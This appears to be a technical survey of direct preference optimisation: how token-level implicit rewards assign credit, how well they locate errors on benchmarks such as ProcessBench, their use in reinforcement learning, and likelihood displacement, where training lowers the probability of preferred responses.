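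*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) analyses how much different kinds of data reveal about a reward. Even unlimited comparisons of whole sequences determine the reward only up to shaping, and they don't determine it at all for situations that never arise. Comparisons between fragments of any length, including single steps, would remove the ambiguity.

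The ambiguity is harmless for choosing words, since both graders favor the same sentences. It matters more when someone uses token rewards to find errors. Suppose any wrong date reduces a response's reward to zero. If the response wrongly says early on that the bridge opened in the 1920s, the value is already zero when the model later writes 1923, so that year has an advantage of zero even though it is false.

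### From the theorem to a trained model

The result describes the best possible policy for a known reward. To conclude that a trained model's token rewards identify the right words, one has to assume that the labels follow the Bradley-Terry model, the comparisons cover all the responses the model might write, the data are unlimited, and training finds the minimum of the loss.

Researchers dispute whether people judge by summed reward. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022) proves that in some decision processes, error-free labels based on summed reward never contain enough information to find the best policies. Hejna, Rafailov and colleagues (2023), in *Contrastive Preference Learning*, assume instead that people judge by regret, or how far each choice falls short of the best one. In their example, two robot movements earn nothing because neither reaches the goal,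 but one moves towards it and the other away. This dispute makes no difference for complete responses to one prompt, because total reward and total advantage differ only by V(s_0), as the telescoping sum shows. The form of the judges' errors matters more, because if judges err as the Bradley-Terry model assumes, how often they disagree reveals the size of a reward gap, but error-free labels show only which response is better.

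Coverage is a much stronger requirement. The value after "1923" depends on every way the sentence might continue, so one labelled continuation gives little information about it. In *The Importance of Online Data*, Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024) study the case where the reference model generates the responses that judges compare. They prove that DPO is guaranteed to approach the best policy only if, for some constant C, no policy makes any response more than C times as probable as the reference model does. Their bound on the shortfall is proportional to C. Since a policy may put all its probability on one response, C must be at least one divided by the reference probability of the rarest response. For a response of fifty tokens, each with probability one half, that is about 10^15, so the condition can hold while the bound is too large to be useful.

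Hejna and colleagues prove that their method, which includes DPO as a special case, recovers the best policy from unlimited comparisons, but it may not from a finite number. They write each comparison as one row of a matrix, with a column for every possible choice in every state. The loss depends only on the product of this matrix and the policy's log-probabilities, so any change to the log-probabilities that preserves the product also preserves the loss. There are far more columns than rows, so many such changes usually exist. The bridge pair has fourteen token rewards that do not cancel automatically, seven in each response, and the loss depends on a single combination of them.

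Better optimisation cannot make up for missing data, because training on a single label per pair keeps rewarding a wider margin between the two responses. *Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation* (2024) proves that perfect optimisation makes every log-ratio gap infinite, however small the true reward difference, when pairs share no responses and each response has its own adjustable parameter.

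### Two policies with the same loss

Suppose that the bridge pair is the only training pair and that the words after the year are no longer certain. Policy A raises the log-probability of 1932 by one nat and lowers that of 1923 by one nat. Policy B doesn't change the log-probability of either year, but lowers that of each of the six words after 1923, "and carries road and rail traffic", by a third of a nat.

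| | Reference model | Policy A | Policy B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of 1932 | 20% | 54% | 20% |
| Probability of 1923 | 60% | 22% | 60% |
| Log-ratio of the chosen response | 0 | +1 | 0 |
| Log-ratio of the rejected response | 0 | −1 | −2 |
| Loss at β = 0.1 | 0.693 | 0.598 | 0.598 |

Both policies have a log-ratio gap of 2 nats, a margin of 0.2 and a loss of 0.598, but only Policy A has learned the date. Policy B writes 1923 as often as before and has only become more likely to finish the sentence differently, perhaps with "and links the city to the North Shore". If B never writes "carries" after "1923 and", the rejected response becomes impossible, the margin becomes infinite and the loss falls to zero, but B still gives the wrong year 60% of the time.

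The theorem about advantages also holds for B, whose token rewards are the correct advantages for a reader who doesn't care about the date but dislikes that particular ending after 1923. Hejna and colleagues prove that their method always learns the optimal advantages for some reward function, however few comparisons it is trained on. Rafailov and colleagues write that how close the learned advantages come to the true ones depends on the training data.

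A different comparison would distinguish the two policies. Suppose judges see two sentences that both say 1923 but end differently, and have no preference because both are equally wrong. Policy A predicts an even split, while Policy B predicts that at least 55% will choose the sentence without the penalised ending. Enough such comparisons would rule out B, but preference datasets rarely include pairs designed to show that a difference does not matter.

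Staying close to the reference model does not reliably favour A either. If each of the six words has a probability of 0.55 after 1923, A's KL divergence from the reference model is about 0.36 and B's is about 0.05. If each has a probability of 0.95, B's divergence rises to about 0.62, so which one is closer depends on how predictable the ending was. The DPO loss does not measure this divergence anyway, because it uses only the probabilities of the responses in the data.

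*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* shows the same lack of constraint in a toy experiment. A small recurrent network chose among three branches at each fork of a tree, and the data contained one preferred path and one rejected path. DPO and two similar losses each moved substantial probability onto some paths that were not in the data. The experiment concerns whole sequences, but its result has the same cause as the choice between A and B.

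### The altered salary

Rafailov and colleagues support their claim about credit assignment with a model trained on real comparisons. They trained Pythia 2.8B to write summaries, then ran DPO for one pass over 64,832 comparisons between summaries of Reddit posts, with β at 0.1. In one post from the test set, the writer had asked for a salary between $38,000 and $45,000, had been offered $38,000 for an entry-level job, and wondered whether to negotiate.

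The researchers took a correct summary and made a second version with two errors, changing the offer to 250k and the entry-level position to a management position. They then coloured each token by its reward. The model picked out both errors, while most other words had similar rewards in the two versions. It marked the second error even though the first came earlier in the same text. In two other examples, it marked a "busted knee" that the researchers had added to a runner's summary and an "iPhone" in a summary about video cameras.

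This is stronger evidence for credit assignment because the model had not trained on the altered pair. Each comparison it trained on had one label, and nobody had marked the wrong words. The model applied something it had learned from other posts to this one, perhaps that figures and details in a summary should match the source.

Three hand-picked examples can't establish how often token rewards identify errors. Rafailov and colleagues call the evidence qualitative and ask for a larger study. They do not report how often the lowest reward falls on an error or on a correct word. They also do not compare the token rewards with a simpler signal, such as how improbable the reference model finds each word. A salary of 250k is an obvious error in a post about $38,000, and a plausible one such as 40k would have been a harder test. The model was also small, and an error has to be picked out from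 far fewer words in a short summary than in a long answer.

By contrast, *Towards Efficient and Effective Alignment of Large Language Models* (2025) shows one pair from another dataset in which DPO gave nearly the same reward to every token. DPO marked some wrong tokens in the rejected response, including "13", but missed subtler differences. This is also a single example, and it comes from a thesis that presents a competing method.

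Token rewards are also unstable during training. *Se-DPO* (Zhao, Wang and Wu, 2026) identified the 20% of tokens with the largest rewards, positive or negative, early and late in a DPO run, and found limited overlap between the two sets. A token's reward varied more across checkpoints when the reference model was less certain which token would come next, with a rank correlation of 0.86 between uncertainty and variance. A large reward may therefore reflect noise at an unpredictable word rather than anything the judges cared about.

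Other researchers had found large rewards on punctuation and line breaks. Zhao and colleagues attribute this to measuring too early in training, because the ranking of tokens gradually approaches the ranking at the final checkpoint. That would happen by the end of any run, whether or not the final ranking was right, so it does not show that the ranking is right. Checking that requires comparing token rewards with known errors, as later quantitative tests do.

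### What could favour the right word

If the loss alone does not favor A or B, which one training produces depends on the rest of the data and on how the network learns. Suppose a hundred pairs contrast 1932 with 1923, each in a differently worded sentence. Policy A lowers the loss on all of them with one change to the odds between the two years, while a policy like B needs a separate change for each wording. During training, the updates to the year add up over the hundred pairs, while those to unrelated endings are scattered. The same mechanism would wrongly make a harmless phrase less likely if it kept appearing in the rejected responses.

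Hejna and colleagues found some evidence in simulated robots that more comparisons help. They used a fixed set of 5,000 recorded movements and increased the number of comparisons per movement. Success rates improved on five of the six tasks. This supports the idea only indirectly, because they measured the robots' success and not whether the model credited the right moments.

Shared parameters can help identify the words that matter even with a single pair. The updates to the identical words after the year largely oppose each other, but raising the probability of 1932 does not conflict with lowering that of 1923. *A Common Pitfall of Margin-based Language Model Alignment* attributes this to the log-probability gradients, which point in similar directions for identical words and in opposing directions for the word that differs.

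A rough calculation illustrates the effect, using invented cosine similarities of 0.9 for each identical word after the year and −0.7 for the year. If all these gradients have equal length and gradients at different positions are unrelated, the year accounts for about three quarters of the first step's increase in the margin. If a hundred identical words follow the year instead of six, its share falls to about 15%. This illustrates why a correction early in a long response may be harder to credit than one near the end.

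Shared features can also let training change the probabilities of responses outside the data. Song and colleagues give an example with three equally likely responses described by two features, (1, 0), (½, ½) and (0, 1). If the data contain only a preference for the second response over the first, training shifts weight from the first feature to the second, and the third response becomes the most likely. That is the right result if the second feature tracks quality, but nothing in the data confirms that it does.

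Developers can also add a rule for choosing among policies with equal loss. Hejna and colleagues multiply the rejected sequence's log-probability by a number below one, which favours policies that keep the data probable. With a multiplier of one half, policy A's gap in the bridge pair becomes 1.5 nats and B's only 1, so A has the lower loss. But a third policy that leaves the years' probabilities unchanged and raises the log-probability of each of the six words after 1932 by a third of a nat would have a gap of 2, and so a lower loss than either. The rule favours making the chosen response more likely, regardless of which words' probabilities rise. Losses that weight individual tokens address the problem more directly.

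Theory also suggests that having a single label per response is at most part of the problem. *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* (2025) compares reinforcement learning from judgements of final outcomes with learning from judgements of each step. It proves that, under standard assumptions about data coverage, learning from outcomes is statistically no harder, up to a factor polynomial in the number of steps. That factor could still be large in practice. If it were the square of the length, it would be 250,000 for a response of 500 tokens. The proof also relies on coverage that a fixed set of preference pairs seldom provides. *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) makes the same point about DPO, arguing that a dataset collected in advance can rarely cover enough responses for the most capable models.

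## Locating errors: tests of the rewards given to words and steps

Rafailov and colleagues' example of an altered salary shows that token rewards can identify an error, but not how often they do. Measuring that requires many responses in which experts have marked the error, a rule for turning rewards into a judgment about errors, and a baseline. Researchers have run such tests mainly in mathematics, where solutions divide easily into steps and a program can check the final answer. They usually score whole steps instead of single tokens.

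A process reward model scores each step of a solution. Developers usually train one on labels for individual steps, which are expensive. An implicit process reward model instead uses the log-ratios from DPO's implicit reward, and is trained only on whether each whole solution was right. If this training assigns credit correctly, the model should still find the wrong step.

### ProcessBench

*ProcessBench* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) collects 3,400 solutions that 12 open models wrote for problems ranging from grade-school arithmetic to mathematical olympiads. Annotators with doctoral-level expertise marked the first wrong step in each solution or declared every step correct. Up to five annotators judged each solution, and the researchers discarded it if no three agreed. This removed about 30% of the solutions, perhaps including many of the hardest. Only the first error counts, because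 it is unclear whether the steps after it should be called correct. For example, if a solution wrongly finds that x is 2, its next step may be valid algebra with the wrong number.

The score combines two accuracies. On solutions with an error, a model must name the exact step, and on solutions without one, it must report that there is none. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two:

$$F_1 = \frac{2\,a_{\text{error}}\,a_{\text{correct}}}{a_{\text{error}} + a_{\text{correct}}}$$

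A model that calls every solution correct scores zero. Accuracies of 30% and 90% give a score of 45, below their ordinary average of 60. A rough floor for blind guessing is about 14, the score from calling a quarter of eight-step solutions correct and picking a step at random in the rest. OpenAI's o1-mini averaged 87.9 in 2024 when Zheng and colleagues asked it to find the first error.

An implicit model can score a step in two ways. If the step runs from token a to token b, the scores are

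$$\text{prefix rule: } \sigma\Big(\beta \sum_{i=1}^{b} \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_i \mid x, y_{<i})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_i \mid x, y_{<i})}\Big), \qquad \text{step rule: } \sigma\Big(\beta \sum_{i=a}^{b} \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_i \mid x, y_{<i})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_i \mid x, y_{<i})}\Big)$$

The first step whose score falls below a cut-off is the predicted error. Suppose the token rewards in four successive steps add up to 0.8, −0.5, 0.3 and −0.9, and the cut-off is 0.5, which corresponds to a sum of zero. The step rule flags the second step. The running totals are 0.8, 0.3, 0.6 and −0.3, so the prefix rule flags the fourth. At this cut-off the prefix rule never flags an earlier step than the step rule does, because the running total can turn negative only during a step whose own sum is negative. The step rule also fits the theory of token rewards better, since a step's sum should measure how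 much that step changed the solution's chance of success.

### The case for free step scores

Yuan, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Free Process Rewards without Process Labels*, argue that training on whole solutions yields a process reward model at no extra cost. Their main proposition concerns the running total of token rewards up to token t:

$$\beta \sum_{i=1}^{t} \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_i \mid x, y_{<i})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_i \mid x, y_{<i})} = \beta \log \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot \mid x, y_{\le t})}\Big[e^{\hat r_\theta(x,y)/\beta}\Big]$$

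The right side is a kind of average of the implicit reward over all the ways the reference model might finish the solution, with extra weight on endings that have a high reward. The equation holds because the exponential on the right is the ratio of the two models' probabilities for the whole solution, which equals the ratio for the first t tokens times the ratio for the ending. The average of the second ratio over endings from the reference model is the sum of the trained model's probabilities for every possible ending, which is one. This leaves only the ratio for the first t tokens.

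The proof does not depend on the loss or the training data. The result therefore covers many losses besides DPO, and the equation holds for any two language models that give every response some probability, including a model trained on random labels. It guarantees that the running total forecasts the model's own implicit reward, but not that this reward reflects correctness. Policy B in the bridge example satisfies the equation even though it never learned the date.

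The evidence therefore has to come from experiments. Yuan and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B on eight solutions to each of 33,000 mathematics problems, using only whether each final answer was right. They tried both DPO on pairs of right and wrong solutions and a cross-entropy loss that trains the model to predict whether a single solution is right. They then measured best-of-N accuracy, which is how often the reward model picks a solution with the right final answer from N solutions written by a generator. The reward model scored each solution by its lowest-scoring step.

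The DPO version averaged 50.4% on problems from the MATH dataset across three generators and three values of N, and the cross-entropy version averaged 48.4%. The main baseline, the researchers' own version of Math-Shepherd, reached 47.8%. Math-Shepherd labels a step by having a model complete the solution from that step several times and checking how often the completions reach the right answer.

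The implicit model beat this baseline with less computation. According to the paper, both models trained on the same data, and the factor of 38.8 refers to the computation needed to collect labels and train. Math-Shepherd needs 80 extra completions for a ten-step solution if it samples eight per step. The abstract, however, says that the implicit model used less than 1/38 of the training data.

Adding Math-Shepherd's step labels to the implicit model's training did not consistently improve it, though Yuan and colleagues warn that those labels are noisy. When they had the trained reward models solve problems, the model trained with DPO did worst, even though it was the best at judging solutions. DPO training lowered Llama's accuracy from 45.2% to 25.8%.

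### Picking a solution without finding the error

A model can pick the correct solution without locating the error in the wrong one. Suppose it scores the steps of a correct solution 0.1, 0.1 and 0.6. A wrong solution has its error in the second step, but the model scores its steps 0.1, 0.1 and −0.9 because only the wrong final answer lowers the score. The model still picks the correct solution, whether it compares total scores or lowest step scores.

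Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, found signs of this in EurusPRM, a pair of implicit models with 7 billion parameters. In more than 40% of responses, the models gave their lowest score to the final step, which usually contains the answer. Their F1 scores on ProcessBench were 31.2 and 31.3. When used to pick from eight candidate solutions, they were less accurate (about 62%) than taking the most common answer (66.2%). Math-Shepherd's released model gave its lowest score to the final step just as often, so the fault isn't peculiar to log-ratios.

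A solution can also reach the right answer through a wrong step. In ProcessBench, 3.5% of the solutions with right answers to grade-school problems contained a wrong step, compared with 51.8% in the hardest set. Best-of-N accuracy counts such a solution as correct, so a model that correctly rejects it may score lower. The two EurusPRM models found the error in only 23.5% and 27.4% of these solutions.

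Zhang and colleagues also trained one 7B model on step labels from different sources, and the two tests ranked the results in opposite orders:

| Source of step labels | Solutions labelled | Best-of-8 accuracy | ProcessBench F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sampled completions, as in Math-Shepherd | 860,000 | 65.9% | 40.1 |
| Another language model's judgement | 860,000 | 65.3% | 46.5 |
| Human annotators | 264,000 | 64.9% | 56.5 |

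The differences are small in best-of-8 accuracy but large in F1. Zhang and colleagues explain that sampled completions measure a solution's chance of reaching a correct answer, not whether the current step is correct. The two can differ because a strong model may recover from an error and a weak one may fail after a correct step. The same distinction applies to implicit models, since even a perfectly learned advantage reflects the chance of eventual success rather than the correctness of the step.

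### Training on every prefix

In *Unleashing Implicit Rewards*, Gao, Chen and colleagues (2026) blame a mismatch between how developers train implicit reward models and how they use them. Training constrains only the total reward for a finished solution, but finding an error depends on how that total is divided among tokens. Many divisions fit the labels equally well, as with policies A and B.

Their remedy, prefix-value learning, applies the outcome label at every token. It averages the log-ratios so far and trains that average directly:

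$$\bar v(t) = \frac{\beta}{t} \sum_{i=1}^{t} \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_i \mid x, y_{<i})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_i \mid x, y_{<i})}, \qquad \mathcal{L} = -\frac{1}{T} \sum_{t=1}^{T} \log \sigma\big(z\,\bar v(t) - m\big)$$

Here T is the solution's length, z is +1 for a correct solution and −1 for a wrong one, and m is a fixed margin, set to 5. The loss pushes the average above m throughout a correct solution and below −m throughout a wrong one. A correct opening gets the wrong label whenever the solution later fails. But similar openings occur in solutions that succeed, so over many samples the score should reflect how often such an opening leads to a correct answer.

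Gao and colleagues trained each kind of reward model from four base models and tested them on ProcessBench. The table gives the average F1 under the step rule. EndoRM takes its token rewards from the fine-tuned model that the other reward models start from. Q-RM is a token-level reward model that learns from pairs of solutions without log-ratios.

| Reward model | Qwen3 0.6B | Llama 3.2 1B | Llama 3.2 3B | Qwen3 8B |
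|---|---|---|---|---|
| EndoRM | 30.6 | 30.2 | 28.8 | 30.8 |
| DPO | 27.8 | 27.5 | 31.9 | 42.4 |
| Implicit, cross-entropy | 25.4 | 27.9 | 30.0 | 42.2 |
| Q-RM | 38.2 | 27.3 | 37.7 | 45.3 |
| Prefix-value | 39.1 | 34.0 | 38.3 | 45.6 |

Gao and colleagues also report results for Qwen3 0.6B under the prefix rule, where the cross-entropy model had an F1 of 23.8 and the prefix-value model had 32.1. These scores are low partly because the model is small, since the same cross-entropy loss reached 42.2 with Qwen3 8B.

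EndoRM is the kind of simple baseline that the salary example lacked. On the two smallest models, it beat both DPO and the cross-entropy loss, so training on outcomes there produced token rewards that were worse at finding errors than a signal available before training. On Qwen3 8B, both losses beat EndoRM by more than 11 points.

Prefix-value learning had the highest average for every base model, though its lead over Q-RM was under one point for three of the four. With Qwen3 8B, it beat the cross-entropy loss by 3.4 points on ProcessBench but by only 0.1 points on best-of-N accuracy. Gao and colleagues also varied how much weight the loss gave to different parts of the solution. With Qwen3 0.6B, giving later tokens more weight made the model better at choosing between whole solutions, and giving earlier tokens more weight made it better at finding errors.

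This comparison doesn't isolate credit assignment. The reward models were trained on solutions with tagged steps, while ProcessBench uses a different format, so a low score may reflect unfamiliar formatting as well as misplaced credit. The new loss also differs from the old ones in its margin, its β and its averaging over length. The margin explains little of the difference in scores, because F1 was still 37.0 without it, but the paper does not test the averaging separately.

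### Making ordinary reward models coherent

*Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* (Nikulkov, 2026) applies a similar idea to reward models that output a score directly instead of through log-ratios. Standard training uses only the score at the last token, so earlier scores are mostly noise. When given the first half of each of two responses, standard reward models picked the judges' preferred response only 48% to 60% of the time.

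Temporally coherent reward modelling adds two penalties to the Bradley-Terry loss for each response. If r_k is the score after token k, and K is the last token, they are

$$a_1 \sum_{k<K} \big(r_k - r_K\big)^2 + a_2 \sum_{k=1}^{K} \big(r_{k-1} - r_k\big)^2$$

The first penalty pulls each score towards the final score, and the second pulls each score towards the next one. In both, training adjusts only the earlier score and treats the later one as a fixed target. The average minimizes expected squared error, so each score should approach the expected final reward given the text so far.

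For Qwen3 32B, accuracy at the halfway point rose from 60.1% to 88.9%, while accuracy on complete responses barely changed. When a list of Fibonacci numbers had 10 in place of 8, the score dropped sharply at the 10.

The gain on ProcessBench was much smaller. With Llama 3.1 8B and the same mathematical training data, the coherent model scored 44.9, against 43.2 for an implicit model trained with DPO and 42.8 for one trained with cross-entropy. The 1.7-point lead over DPO is smaller than the 4.6 points that Gao and colleagues' smallest DPO model gained when its scoring rule was changed. Nikulkov chose a scoring rule and cut-off for each model using the grade-school part of ProcessBench itself, which Zheng and colleagues had also used to choose cut-offs.

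Two other results in the paper cast doubt on what these scores measure. A coherent model trained on general preference data predicted which general response would win with 84.7% accuracy at the halfway point, but scored only 23.7 on ProcessBench, so predicting the winner is a different skill from finding a wrong step. Removing the reference model from the DPO version's scores lowered its average F1 only from 43.2 to 42.8, and raised its F1 on the two hardest sets from 28.0 to 34.1 and from 26.7 to 36.7. The theory depends on the ratio between the two models' probabilities, but the trained model's probabilities alone located errors about as well.

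Outcome labels still compare well with step labels from sampled completions. Two models based on Llama 3.1 8B and trained on such step labels scored 28.4 and 26.6, far below the implicit versions. But Zhang and colleagues' best 7B model reached 73.5 by training only on solutions where sampled completions and a language model's judgement agreed on where the error was. It also started from a model specialised in mathematics, which accounts for some of the gap. *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026) concludes that step annotations remain particularly important for ProcessBench.

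*Neglected Free Lunch from Post-training* (2026) gives a more optimistic account of agents, which act over many steps using tools. It scores their actions by the log-ratio between a model trained with reinforcement learning and its base version, and describes the resulting signals as reliable. It also notes that the telescoping sum no longer holds when the environment responds unpredictably, because the agent's prospects then change for reasons other than its own choices.

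### Using token rewards in reinforcement learning

Token rewards that are too crude to find a particular error might still help training if they are right on average. *Process Reinforcement through Implicit Rewards* (Cui et al., 2025) tests this with PRIME, which keeps updating an implicit process reward model on the language model's current solutions. As Wang and colleagues describe it, PRIME combines this reward model's token rewards with the reward for a right final answer and compares each solution with others for the same problem.

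Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Base trained with PRIME scored 15.1% higher on average across several reasoning benchmarks than the model after supervised fine-tuning. Reinforcement learning on final answers alone also improves such a model, so this comparison can't show what the token rewards contributed.

Gao and colleagues provide the missing comparison. Their baseline is group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which samples several solutions to a problem and reinforces those that score above the group's average. The table shows average accuracy on five sets of mathematics problems.

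| Training | Qwen3 0.6B | Llama 3.2 1B | Llama 3.2 3B | Qwen3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning only | 11.6% | 3.6% | 9.3% | 28.7% |
| GRPO, final answers only | 14.5% | 4.2% | 9.8% | 33.5% |
| PRIME | 15.2% | 3.9% | 9.2% | 34.4% |
| GRPO with DPO token rewards | 14.0% | 4.5% | 8.8% | 34.3% |
| GRPO with prefix-value rewards | 16.3% | 4.7% | 9.9% | 36.3% |

PRIME beat training on final answers by less than one point on both Qwen models and did slightly worse on both Llama models. Without token rewards, PRIME would therefore have kept most of its gain over supervised fine-tuning on the Qwen models. Prefix-value rewards added 1.8 and 2.8 points on the Qwen models but made little difference on the Llama models.

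*DPO Meets PPO* (Zhong et al., 2025) introduced Reinforced Token Optimization, which uses DPO's token log-ratios as rewards in reinforcement learning from human feedback. The row for DPO token rewards gives results for the same kind of reward, but with a different algorithm and on mathematics instead of human preferences. The rewards helped two models and hurt the other two.

Even where accuracy improved, better credit assignment may not be the reason. For Qwen3 0.6B, Gao and colleagues' full method, which also updates likely tokens that the model did not choose, reaches 16.7%, against 14.7% with the older implicit rewards. Switching to prefix-value rewards accounts for 0.7 points of that gain. The other 1.3 points came from a separate change to the reward model's updates during training, which now give more weight to the rarer outcome on each problem and adjust for the problem's difficulty.

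Gao and colleagues also tested the token rewards directly. They cut solutions off at random points, tried the five most likely next tokens, and let the model finish each version once. The correlation between a token's reward and whether the solution succeeded was 0.02. A single token rarely decides the outcome, and one completion is a noisy measure, so even perfect rewards might correlate only weakly with success. Gao and colleagues conclude that the token rewards do not estimate long-run success and only nudge the model towards text that the reward model prefers. A sharper test would shuffle the token rewards within each solution while keeping their total fixed. If accuracy improved just as much, the improvement could not be due to which tokens received which rewards.

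Errors in the rewards can also accumulate. Wang and colleagues describe PURE, a method based on the premise that summing imperfect process rewards over the rest of a solution lets the model exploit steps whose scores are too high.

In Nikulkov's experiment with open-ended text, using a coherent reward model saved computation but did not improve quality. The experiment used proximal policy optimisation (PPO), an algorithm that normally trains a separate model to predict future reward. Replacing that model with a frozen coherent reward model cut peak memory use by 27% and the time per step by 19%. A variant with a small trainable component saved memory but not time. An AI judge preferred responses from the model trained with this variant 33.7% of the time and the standard model's responses 34.3% of the time.

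## Near-identical responses and the falling probability of the preferred one

The DPO loss depends only on the gap between two log-ratios, so training can lower it while making the chosen response less probable. Suppose the reference model gives each of two responses a log-probability of −100, and training lowers the chosen response to −110 and the rejected one to −140. With β at 0.1, the implicit rewards are −1 and −4, so the margin is 3 and the loss has fallen from 0.69 to 0.05. The model also ranks the responses correctly, with the chosen one 30 nats ahead. But it is now about 22,000 times less likely to write the chosen response than it was before training.

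Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) named this likelihood displacement in *Unintentional Unalignment*. They define it as occurring when training lowers both the loss and the average log-probability of the chosen responses in the training set. Probabilities sum to one, so other responses must become more likely. They call the displacement benign if those other responses are as good as the chosen one, and catastrophic if they are much worse. In the example, the model had almost no chance of writing that exact text even before training, so its lower probability hardly matters compared with which other responses become more likely.

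### One prompt and one word

Razin and colleagues used single-token responses to see where the probability goes. Each prompt contained a statement for the model to agree or disagree with. They fine-tuned three models on the chosen words and then ran DPO on one randomly selected prompt. The table shows the chosen word's average probability over ten such runs, before DPO and after its largest fall during training.

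| Model | Chosen over rejected | Probability of the chosen word | Notable words that gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 1B | Yes over No | 96% → 27% | other forms of "yes" |
| OLMo 1B | No over Never | 85% → 1% | another form of "no", but also "yes" |
| Gemma 2B | Yes over No | 99% → 77% | other forms of "yes" |
| Gemma 2B | No over Never | 65% → 44% | other forms of "no", but also "yes" and "yeah" |
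| Llama 3 8B | Yes over No | 99% → 3% | other forms of "yes" |
| Llama 3 8B | Sure over Yes | 98% → 39% | other forms of "sure", but also "maybe", "no" and "never" |

When the two words had opposite meanings, the probability lost by the preferred answer mostly went to the same answer with a different capital letter or a space in front, which is harmless. When they had similar meanings, some of it went to the opposite answer. The results were similar in models without the initial fine-tuning and with another preference loss, IPO. The figures describe the worst point of each run, so they don't show how the models ended up.

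### How training on "No" can raise "Yes"

A language model turns the text so far into a vector, the hidden embedding. Each token in the vocabulary also has a vector, the unembedding, and the token's logit is the inner product of the two. Training on a pair moves the hidden embedding in the direction of the chosen token's unembedding minus the rejected token's. This changes the logit of every token whose unembedding has a component in that direction.

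The effect appears in a toy model with one-number embeddings. The unembeddings are −1 for No, −2 for Never and +1 for Yes, and a fixed offset for each word sets the starting probabilities at 85%, 5% and 10%. Raising the hidden embedding by one changes the three logits by −1, −2 and +1. This widens the lead of No, the preferred response, over Never, and the DPO loss falls from 0.69 to 0.64. But the probability of No drops from 85% to 53% while that of Yes rises from 10% to 46%, because the change in the embedding that favors No over Never favors Yes even more.

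Training also changes the unembeddings, which pushes No up. Razin and colleagues derive the balance of these forces for a single pair of one-token responses:

$$\frac{d}{dt}\log \pi(y_w) \;\propto\; A - (1 - \pi_w + \pi_l)\,\langle W_w, W_l\rangle - \sum_{z \neq y_w,\, y_l} \pi_z\,\langle W_z,\; W_w - W_l\rangle$$

Here W_w, W_l and W_z are the unembeddings of the chosen token, the rejected token and any other token z, and π_w, π_l and π_z are their probabilities. A is never negative and groups the terms that raise the chosen token's probability. That probability falls if the chosen token's unembedding is similar enough to the rejected token's, or if the unembeddings of likely alternatives point in the direction of W_w − W_l.

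### A similarity score for whole responses

In longer responses, the hidden embeddings at every position also matter. Razin and colleagues summarise their effect in the centered hidden embedding similarity (CHES) score:

$$\text{CHES}(y_w, y_l) = \Big\langle \sum_{k=1}^{|y_w|} h_{w,k},\; \sum_{k=1}^{|y_l|} h_{l,k} \Big\rangle - \Big\| \sum_{k=1}^{|y_w|} h_{w,k} \Big\|^2$$

The vector h_{w,k} is the hidden embedding from which the model predicts the k-th token of the chosen response, and h_{l,k} is the corresponding embedding for the rejected response. A higher score predicts a larger fall in the chosen response's probability. The derivation treats hidden embeddings as free parameters and covers training on a single pair. It also sets to 1 a group of coefficients that lie between −2 and 2 and are mostly positive in practice.

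To test the score, Razin and colleagues ranked the pairs in UltraFeedback by CHES, took 512 pairs around each of five percentiles, and trained a separate model on each group. The higher a group's score, the more probability its chosen responses lost, with no exceptions among the five groups. In the lowest-scoring groups, the chosen responses gained probability. Two other measures of similarity, the number of edits separating the texts and the inner product of their last hidden embeddings, did not predict these losses.

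However, the score depends heavily on length. In Llama 3 8B, over 99% of the inner products between hidden embeddings on this dataset were positive, so a longer rejected response adds more positive terms to the score. If every hidden embedding were the same unit vector, a chosen response of 100 tokens paired with a rejected one of 200 would score 10,000, and the reverse pair would score −20,000. Razin and colleagues noticed that high-scoring pairs often had longer rejected responses, but did not test the difference in length as an alternative predictor. They defined a length-normalised score and used it in their next experiment.

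CHES is also an unusual measure of similarity, because two identical responses score zero. The two sentences about the Sydney Harbour Bridge, which differ only in the year, would score close to zero. A pair with no phrases in common could score far higher if the rejected response were longer. The success of CHES on UltraFeedback is therefore weak evidence about pairs that differ by one word.

### Training a model to refuse

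Razin and colleagues used DPO to train Gemma 2B IT and Llama 3 8B Instruct with the sole aim of making them refuse unsafe requests. Each model wrote two responses to each unsafe prompt taken from SORRY-Bench, a test of whether models refuse such requests, and was then trained on its own pairs. A judge model labelled every response as a refusal or not, and refusals were preferred over non-refusals. When both responses were of the same type, a reward model chose the preferred one.

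Llama's refusal rate on the training prompts fell from 74.4% to 33.4%, and Gemma's fell from 80.5% to 54.8%. The rates on held-out prompts fell by similar amounts. For more than 70% of the prompts, both responses were refusals, so most of the examples trained the model to make one refusal less likely than another, which resembles the choice between "No" and "Never". Training only on pairs of refusals or only on pairs of non-refusals also lowered the refusal rate.

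Keeping only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-normalised CHES scores prevented the drop in refusal rates. Adding a loss term that directly raises the chosen response's probability also prevented it, but filtering raised the refusal rate more. Results were similar when keeping up to 15% of the pairs, but refusal rates fell again beyond that. The comparison doesn't include a random subset of the same size, so some of the benefit may come from training on less data. Pairs of two refusals or two non-refusals tended to score higher than pairs with one of each, so keeping only the mixed pairs might also work, without computing any embeddings.

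### Rival explanations

Before CHES, Pal and colleagues attributed the falling probability to pairs with a small edit distance in their 2024 paper *Smaug*. According to Razin and colleagues, they showed the effect in controlled settings. The bridge pair shows how this could happen. With the probabilities used earlier, DPO pushes the logit of "carries" up by 0.40 after the right year and down by 0.45 after the wrong one. If the network treats the two contexts alike, the net push is −0.05, and the word becomes less likely after both years. Over a long identical ending, many small losses like this could outweigh the gain at the year.

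Razin and colleagues ranked groups of UltraFeedback pairs by edit distance, and the chosen responses gained probability in almost every group. This result counts against edit distance as a general explanation for displacement. But most pairs in that dataset differ nearly everywhere, so the result is weak evidence about a dataset made up entirely of near-copies. Edit distance could cause displacement in such data even if it doesn't predict it elsewhere.

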